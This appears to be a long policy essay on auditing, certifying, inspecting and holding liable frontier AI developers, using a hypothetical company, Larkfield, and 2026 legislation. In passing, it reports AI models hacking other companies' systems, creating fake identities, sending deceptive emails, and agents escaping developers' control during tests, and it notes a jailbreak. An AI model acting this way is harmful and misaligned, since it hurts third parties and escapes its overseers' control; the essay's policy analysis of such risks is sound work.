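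Ball also objects to giving one agency a monopoly on regulation. If a single inspector relies on a flawed test, the flaw affects the inspection of every laboratory. If three auditors used different methods that each missed a dangerous capability 30 percent of the time, and the methods failed independently, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But all three would have to examine the same model, and in Ball's market each company picks one auditor. Competition would improve audits over the years, as auditors copied the methods that caught the most problems, but it would do little to catch problems in models on sale today.

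Ball also expects that a central regulator would attract lobbying from industries that AI threatens, such as law, health care and education. They might press for rules that protect their incomes, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. The unexplained federal order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June gave companies another reason to prefer examiners who don't work for whichever administration is in power.

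### What an auditor could conclude

An audit can mean three weeks of testing from outside or several years of access to everything a company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. Its 48 authors include Ball and staff of METR and Apollo Research. Some work for organizations that would gain business from the plan, and not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

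The auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere. Larkfield's public model might have excellent safeguards while a preview version for business partners has weak ones. An engineer might loosen a filter the day after the audit. Or the public service might be secure while the model weights are on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without any safeguards.

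| Level | Time | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
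| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

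At the first level, an auditor would run its own biological tests on Larkfield's model and read the documents Larkfield supplied. After three weeks of testing, it might report that it found no evidence that the model could reliably help with a biological attack. These checks would catch a model that readily gives out dangerous instructions, or an obvious gap between the company's policy and its paperwork. They could easily miss an ability that only elaborate prompting brings out, and they would miss anything Larkfield deliberately hid, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

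A second-level auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It would repeat some of Larkfield's tests, read the release checklist, and ask staff whether managers followed it. It would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. It could then say that it had reproduced the company's results and that Larkfield had followed its release procedure for this model. If Larkfield had run a test five times and reported only the best result, the audit could reveal it. But the auditor examines samples and assumes that they are representative, so it could miss another model that Larkfield had trained in secret.

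To rule that out, a third-level auditor would account for the company's compute. Say Larkfield owns 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and its records account for 95 percent of their use over a year. The unexplained 5 percent equals 1,500 chips running all year, or about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly half the legal threshold for a frontier model. With better records, the auditor could conclude that Larkfield had made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, though it would still be assuming that nobody had compromised the monitoring equipment. At this level, Brundage and colleagues would no longer let the audited company pay the auditor, and an oversight body would receive the full reports.

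At the fourth level, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. They would take some chips apart to look for tampering, offer bounties to employees who report hidden computing, and arrive unannounced. They could then determine whether the company had complied with agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to evade them. This level is intended for, among other things, an agreement between the United States and China in which neither side trusts the other. Under the proposal, it would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement, and access to national security information. A private audit at this level is very close to a government inspection.

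Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at these levels are good at finding mistakes but much worse at finding fraud, which is a serious limit. They can still be useful. Anthropic's breaches, for example, came from misconfigured tests, and a second-level audit that happened to examine the test setup might have found the error.

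Any conclusion would also go out of date quickly. The authors want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change would count. Cost is a smaller problem, since an audit at $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of Larkfield's revenue. Skilled people are scarcer, and the authors estimate that only a few hundred work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. They expect the field could probably grow enough to cover the industry at the lower levels, but it could not immediately provide the higher levels to everyone.

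### What certification offers a careless company

Ball proposes protection from some lawsuits as an incentive for AI developers to accept audits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards, and be audited every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. A developer that didn't take part would stay under existing law.

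Larkfield, a hypothetical careless company, expects to lose $200 million a year in lawsuits over misuse, and meeting a strict certifier's standards would cost it $60 million a year. Its careful rival, Brightwater, expects to lose only $20 million and would spend $5 million on certification because it already meets most of the standards. If certification removed these losses, Larkfield would gain $140 million a year and Brightwater $15 million. The best feature of Ball's plan is that it appeals most to the company that most needs to improve.

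If a lenient certifier requires only $5 million of work, Larkfield gains $195 million and stays careless. People hurt by its customers' misuse can then no longer recover anything from it.

Ball includes two safeguards against this. The first is that a developer loses its protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, though ordinary negligence remains protected. The second is harsher. If a certifier neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its license, and all its clients immediately lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

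The lenient certifier saves Larkfield $55 million a year, and a revocation would cost the company $200 million in the year it happened, so Larkfield should choose the lenient one unless it sees more than a 27.5 percent chance of revocation each year. A smaller chance would be enough to deter Larkfield if it could not regain its protection for several years. However, a commission might hesitate to punish a certifier that served most of the industry, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits on the same day. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

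The bargain offers little to a careless company that expects to win its lawsuits anyway. It also doesn't protect a company from liability for its own use of a model. Strangers harmed by a model that escaped from its developer's test environment could still sue, so the protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Ball would also accept narrower versions. A legislature could limit full protection to incidents with, say, less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

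Brundage and colleagues are wary of such bargains. They write that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it even with the best available practices.

### What California has enacted

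An early version of SB 813 was closer to Ball's plan than the final law is. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of the bill. In the early version, certification might have protected developers in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers much less protection. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit, as Mondaq reports. A court may consider the audit, but the company can't rely on it alone to defeat the claim.

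Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Together the laws create two classes of auditor. AB 1405 covers ordinary auditors, who check whether a company's AI controls satisfy state law. From 1 January 2029, they must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency to sell or carry out such audits in California. Under SB 813, an auditor may also apply to the agency for the title of independent verification organization by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. It would then report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding that bears on its independence.

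If Larkfield hired a registered auditor, that auditor could have no financial, business or other interest likely to impair its objectivity. It could not review its own earlier work. Nor could it assign someone who had been responsible for the same matters at Larkfield in the past 12 months. Its signed report would have to state:

- the scope and aims of the audit, and its limitations
- the results, with supporting documents
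- how to fix any deficiencies
- whether Larkfield had followed its own safety standards

The auditor would keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. If the agency confirmed a violation of the law, it could remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

But neither law requires Larkfield or any other developer to have an audit, and the agency's main task is to decide who is fit to perform one. An earlier version of SB 813 went further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have had a state commission publish minimum standards for assessing AI models, as well as more demanding ones that reflected emerging best practice.

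SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for when the auditors' register opens, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for expert advice, due by 16 November, on placing verification organizations inside frontier laboratories and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. That request led to the state's November report. If legislators adopt the report's plan for independent checks, California's voluntary audits could become compulsory for frontier developers before the registration deadline.

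### The two federal drafts

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. They revised the provisions on frontier AI and introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Verification organizations with a federal license | Independent auditors; for the largest developers, licensed verification organizations as well |
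| How often | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Every year; continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Developers above 10^26 operations, in tiers set by revenue and AI development spending |
| Position in early December 2026 | A discussion draft, whose frontier provisions went into the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; Congress has not passed it |

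Under the June draft, auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it complied with the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the director of CAISI could also have ordered an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. An auditor might have had to issue a supplementary report if new information undermined an earlier favorable finding. These provisions partly address the problem of audits going out of date.

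Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares the federal draft with the Illinois audit. Illinois leaves its standards for auditors vague and has the company pay them, so he expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble. The federal draft would have let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest, minimum standards for audits and the loss of licenses. But Bullock found that although CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, a company that hired one and provided its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office signaled that it might be willing to fix this.

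The FRONTIER Act has more tiers. Its yearly audit applies to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top-tier thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Larkfield would join perhaps five real companies in the top tier if it had spent, say, $12 billion on development in that time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

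The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but the bill appropriates nothing for the office that would run its system. Ball's worry about underfunded government inspectors applies equally to this office, since without staff it could issue licenses but couldn't check how the holders use them. The bill would also override state laws on frontier audits, so a weak federal system could replace a stronger one in Illinois or California. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

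### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The strongest objection to private auditing is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry about being rehired. AI evaluators already describe this kind of pressure. Brundage and colleagues point to rubber-stamping in financial audits before the 2008 crisis.

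Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year, $4 million of it from Larkfield, and finds that Larkfield skipped a biological test. If the auditor reports this, it has a 50 percent chance of losing Larkfield as a client, an expected loss of $2 million a year. If it keeps quiet and the regulator finds out, it loses its license and the whole $20 million. Reporting therefore makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent. If all the auditor's income came from Larkfield, that chance would have to be above 50 percent.

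In general, the chance of detection must exceed the client's share of the auditor's income multiplied by the chance of losing that client. Other professions often treat getting 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees from one client as a warning sign. Frontier auditors would struggle to stay below that because there are only about five leading companies, and an auditor that worked equally for all of them would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

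The threat of losing a license, which Ball, California and the federal drafts all use, deters misconduct only if someone checks the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of public companies. The new body might give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat part of an audit. If it did this for one audit in five and always found serious omissions, the auditor in the example would face a 20 percent chance of discovery. That would make it in the auditor's interest to report the skipped test, although the auditor with a single client would still be better off keeping quiet.

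Having the state assign auditors addresses the cause more directly, and the California report raises this as a possibility. If Larkfield can't choose or dismiss its auditor, the auditor has no contract to protect by keeping quiet. Its staff might still hope for better-paid jobs at Larkfield. AB 1405 restricts people who move from a company to its auditor, but Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move the other way. Officials could also misuse assignment by sending a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. Choosing at random from a list of qualified auditors could prevent this, provided the list was long enough.

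Under pooled fees, companies would pay into a common fund and a regulator would pay the auditors from it. If five companies each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would receive $25 million a year. New York and Illinois already collect part of their regulators' running costs from large developers, so there is precedent for a levy. Pooling does little if Larkfield can still choose the most lenient auditor on the list, so it works best when auditors are also assigned. Assignment also works better with pooling, because a company that pays its auditor directly can argue over hours and delay payments.

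Insurers could pay the auditors instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that owes at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one. There is little evidence on any of these payment models, and Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them. One of the few direct tests is a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

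ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should instead do the first audits itself, because no independent market for them exists yet, and hand them over gradually if a healthy one develops. Officials would approve the private auditors and could still step in if they failed. ARI also rejects Ball's bargain, arguing that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

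The government would not depend on Larkfield for its income, which is a large advantage while there are too few auditors to assign at random. But ARI's plan brings back slow agencies and small budgets. It could also stall, because private firms have little reason to train auditors while the government does all the work. A legislature could reduce that risk by having CAISI lead the first audits, with private teams paid from a common fund working under it. The teams would gain experience inside the laboratories, and officials would see how each team worked before deciding which to license.

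## The case for voluntary controls and liability instead

Government inspectors and licensed auditors both need a standard for judging laboratories. Opponents of compulsory inspection argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good one, and that officials who try will slow useful technology and gain powers they may abuse. They would rather let companies build their own controls and leave prosecutors and courts to punish failures.

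### Learning safety from use

Dean Ball made a careful version of this argument in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. By then the government had forced Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Ball had worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan, and he disclosed in the post that he would be working for OpenAI next. He wrote that the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, so it would refuse every request until it had a standard.

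Ball thinks a good standard can come only from experience. Anthropic released Fable 5 with very strict guardrails, some of which Ball considered excessive. If the model had stayed on sale, Anthropic could have seen where the guardrails got in the way of harmless work and adjusted them without making the model less safe. Ball compares this to cybersecurity, which nobody could have worked out in advance when software was new.

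He also thinks AI is much more likely to turn out badly if only the government and a few powerful companies can use the best models. Delay is also expensive, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If Larkfield has four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time.

The argument about experience works better for some dangers than for others. Millions of users can show Larkfield that a filter is too strict or too loose, but they can't show it whether its test computers are properly sealed off from the internet. Flaws in that kind of isolation were behind several of the summer's break-ins.

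Ball doesn't oppose all compulsion. His 2025 plan made certification voluntary, but by June 2026 he listed compulsory certification of the largest laboratories as one option, alongside rewards such as protection from lawsuits. He mainly objects to officials approving each model before release.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers voluntary testing. Its *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) questions whether the president has the legal authority to make laboratories submit to vetting. It proposes that laboratories share with CAISI any models that have new capabilities, and that the federal cybersecurity agency fund an effort to help other governments and companies prepare. Laboratories would have a reason to volunteer, since doing so could spare them a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules. But that reason weakens if they stop expecting stricter rules.

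The Trump administration has changed course more than once. It signed an order against state AI rules in December 2025, then stopped a model six months later. In September 2026, after leading executives had called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with this position. At one event, they said the hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies building AI for defense and security, which explains their support but doesn't show that the policy is safe.

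### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it runs to 308 words. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which each company agreed to set up:

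1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company acts on them.

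Suppose Larkfield's monitoring shows that an agent has reached the open internet during a test. The internal team should notice and get the fault fixed. If it doesn't, the outside auditor may find the fault and report it to the board committee, which can overrule a manager rushing to release the model. If the committee does nothing, no one has to report the fault outside the company.

The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish their reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade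 Commission, told KSL that the voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific testing guidelines, which the accord lacks.

The administration's AI task force then met the companies on 3 December, and they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first meeting of their board committees by the same day. Companies that miss these dates will not be fined, though they will be embarrassed.

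The board committee is the most promising part. Directors are senior enough to delay a release, and a written warning to them would hurt the company's case if it later went to court. However, Larkfield employs the internal team and pays the auditor. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told KSL that this structure leaves evaluators open to undue pressure. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the accord would not help them find out.

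The administration's other tool is prosecution. In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, partly to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December, the department also announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programs. The guidance emphasizes limits on what automated systems may do alone, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Prosecutors already consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company, so they might treat Larkfield more leniently if it had followed the accord. But a company can run a dangerous test without committing a crime, in which case prosecutors can't charge it.

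The accord may not stay voluntary. Its signers agreed that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense, and Democrats, many of whom want more oversight of AI, won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

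### Small companies and open models

Inspections cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. If inspections cost every developer $10 million a year in fees and staff time, Larkfield would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend 25 percent. The start-up might sell itself to Larkfield instead.

Size thresholds address most of this objection. If inspections apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the threshold for the main duties in the three state laws, the start-up in this example pays nothing and the inspected companies pay at most 2 percent of revenue.

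But an exemption can't stop customers from preferring companies that the government has checked. In August, the White House and the largest AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework under which the government may review a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people see this as an advantage for companies trying to catch up, while others fear that customers will choose closed models because the government has approved them.

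A hospital choosing between a model that officials have reviewed and a free one they haven't might well pick the first, even if the second is just as safe. Small developers could avoid this disadvantage if they had the right to request the same review at public expense. They could then decide whether approval was worth the wait.

Defenders of open models have a further reason to worry about stop orders. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, so officials who want to control open models have to act before publication. A long review could make a small laboratory that publishes its work for free give up. Exempting small companies wouldn't solve the problem, because an open model from a small company could be as dangerous as a closed one from a large company.

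The August framework also suggests that making controls voluntary doesn't by itself protect small companies. The administration discussed it with a handful of firms and did not publish it. Start-ups can't prepare for thresholds they aren't allowed to see, whereas they could read a statute and comment on a proposed rule.

### Outdated standards

Ball warned in June that a standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. Suppose a law requires Larkfield to ask every new model 200 biology questions, and by next year every model answers them all correctly. Larkfield would still have to run the test and inspectors would record the results, and the staff who did this work would have less time to design a better test.

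Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring companies to have effective controls and submit them to independent testing, without specifying either in detail. The National Law Review expects such a rule to remain suitable for longer than one that specifies exactly how a company must build its models. But someone still has to decide what counts as effective. If the company decides, Larkfield can set itself an easy target and meet it. Ball accepts this criticism of audits that compare laboratories only with their own frameworks. He answers that the laboratories are currently best placed to write good standards, and that auditors could help improve those standards after a few years of working inside the laboratories.

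A simpler safeguard would be for every required test to expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it. The 200 questions would then disappear by default. The regulator might let a useful test lapse by mistake, but restoring it would be easier than removing a useless one that companies had built their procedures around.

### Delay and China

When the government took Fable 5 off the market, Chinese developers were releasing open models that were almost as capable as some of the best American ones and much cheaper, according to CNBC's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* (2026). Several technology executives and investors complained that the three-week suspension gave these developers time to catch up. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much the developers gained from it.

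Taking a model off sale also need not delay the next one, because Larkfield's engineers can keep doing research while inspectors read its records and interview its staff. Only testing before release has to delay sales, and some of it can run alongside Larkfield's own tests. The August framework could delay research more, because it would reportedly limit companies' own employees' access to a model under review. Engineers who use their best model to help build its successor would then lose up to a month of that help.

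Inspections can also protect an American lead. If Larkfield stores its weights on a poorly secured server, a thief could give a Chinese rival in one day what Larkfield took a year to build. An inspector who gets the server fixed may preserve more of that lead than a month of testing would take away.

Chip exports probably matter more to the race than a few weeks of review. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Still, a government willing to approve those sales has a weak case for saying that a month of safety tests would cause too much delay.

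### False comfort

A passed inspection could make people careless. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and inspectors catch 60 of them. They pass the other 40 and all 900 safe ones, so a model that passes still has about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous. Customers who take the pass as a guarantee may drop their precautions.

The inspections would do more harm than good in this way only if the 40 dangerous models that got through each did more than two and a half times as much damage as before, which seems unlikely. But if inspectors catch only 10 dangerous models, 90 get through, and an increase of just over 11 percent in the damage from each would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger against a superficial inspection than against a thorough one.

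It also applies to the accord, whose signers wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence. An unpublished report by an auditor the company chose is a poor basis for confidence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, similarly criticized an early plan for federal review, arguing that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

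Outside testers can also cause accidents. Nolan reports that Irregular, a security company testing a Meta model, misconfigured the test and accidentally gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models against real people and organizations during its own tests in July, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters. It is now building better network controls and live monitoring. A law that gives inspectors access to dangerous models should hold the inspectors' test facilities to the same standards as the laboratories.

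### The June order and the danger of abuse

The order against Anthropic is the best evidence for the fear that officials will misuse their power. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company took both models offline altogether.

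CNN identified Amazon as the company that had found the jailbreak. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick says Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

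Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and often spoke about the dangers of AI, and CNBC describes him as a target of the administration. The Pentagon had earlier labeled the company a supply chain risk (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). This does not prove that the order was a punishment, because the flaw may have been as serious as officials thought, but the government published no reasons that anyone could check.

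Officials acted against Anthropic under export laws that weren't written for frontier models, and Anthropic got no due process. Bullock concludes that Congress should replace this power with one that has rules, while others conclude that government should be kept out. An official with a grudge would find it harder to act if he had to show test results and face a judge within days.

The secrecy of the August framework supports his argument. Under a presidential order from June, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the tests behind the decision may be classified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's policy. Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's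 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that the public could hold officials to account.

A new statute would limit officials only if it also stopped them from using the export laws to get around it. If Congress created a careful procedure but left those laws unchanged, an official who couldn't meet the new standard of proof could send another letter like the one in June. Anthropic's October draft is meant to prevent this by barring other agencies from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but if the new procedure proves too slow, no other agency could step in.

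### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution already limits inspectors, because it forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. Whether an inspector could enter an AI laboratory without a warrant depends mainly on three Supreme Court cases about much more ordinary businesses.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made the warrant easy to get, since an inspector doesn't have to suspect a violation. He can instead show that he chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI inspectors, the plan might be a yearly visit to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

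*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that police had inspected without a warrant, as state law allowed. They found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a closely regulated business, whose owners can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
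- The law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court later read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), striking down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand. Its objection was that a hotel could be punished for refusing before anyone neutral had reviewed the demand. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels had to follow many rules, but the Court found that running one posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

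An AI laboratory more plausibly poses that kind of risk than a hotel does, and the industry's newness wouldn't rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed inspections of mines without a warrant, the Court said it would be absurd to exclude new industries, and gave nuclear power as an example. But hardly anyone regulates AI laboratories closely yet. California's law has been in force for less than a year and consists mostly of disclosure duties. As of December 2026, a laboratory would probably not count as closely regulated. A detailed federal inspection law would strengthen the case that it should, though after *Patel* the outcome would still be uncertain.

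Inspectors could manage without the exception. A judge can issue an inspection warrant without telling the company, so surprise visits would still be possible. In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant. If they only want Larkfield's test records, they can demand them in writing and let the company object to a judge. These steps might take a few days, but they would reduce the risk of abuse, because an official who wanted to harass one company would have to explain to a judge why it was selected under the neutral plan.

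### Leaving it to the courts

Liability is the main alternative to inspection. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm, and no official needs to tell it how.

Suppose Larkfield has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage, and could cut the chance to 1 percent by spending $50 million a year on isolating its test computers. This would save it $80 million a year in expected damages (4 percent of $2 billion), so it should spend the money. Its engineers can choose the cheapest effective method, change it whenever they find a better one, and release a model without waiting for approval. Liability therefore avoids most of the problems of delay and outdated standards.

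California is now trying this against OpenAI. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. He argues that its inadequate safeguards broke the state's consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes agents getting into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and taking control of critical systems at OpenAI. The state wants financial penalties and a court order that would change how the company works. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

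The suit also shows that liability depends on information. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. People can't sue over an accident they never hear about. Inspection would make liability work better if inspectors had access to the logs, because they could then give courts the evidence. In November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for liability rules together with compulsory incident reporting and government power to halt dangerous models, according to Lau and colleagues.

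The courts are also slow. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that new generations of models are now weeks apart. By the time a court rules on the model that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI may have replaced it many times.

Nor is it clear how large the penalties would be. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, which would not require the state to prove carelessness. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, the penalty would be $800,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, but $10 billion if it counted a million users as a million violations.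 A company can't sensibly decide how much to spend on safety when the possible penalty varies this much.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield could pay $40 billion before going bankrupt, and has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $150 million a year would reduce the chance to 0.3 percent. For the public, this is worth $400 million a year (0.2 percent of $200 billion). But Larkfield can lose only $40 billion, so the safeguard is worth just $80 million a year to the company, which doesn't buy it. Larkfield would need at least $75 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

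Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but it is hard to imagine an insurer covering $200 billion for one company. Courts could instead award punitive damages for near misses. If a break-in that did $10 million of damage had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming the $200 billion catastrophe, a court could add $200 million to the damages while Larkfield could still pay. However, nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and this award would be 20 times.

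## The case for a legal minimum of spending on safety

A company that could never pay for a $200 billion catastrophe has too little reason to spend money on preventing one. A legislature could still require Larkfield to spend a minimum share of its resources on safety, even if inspectors found nothing wrong with its models.

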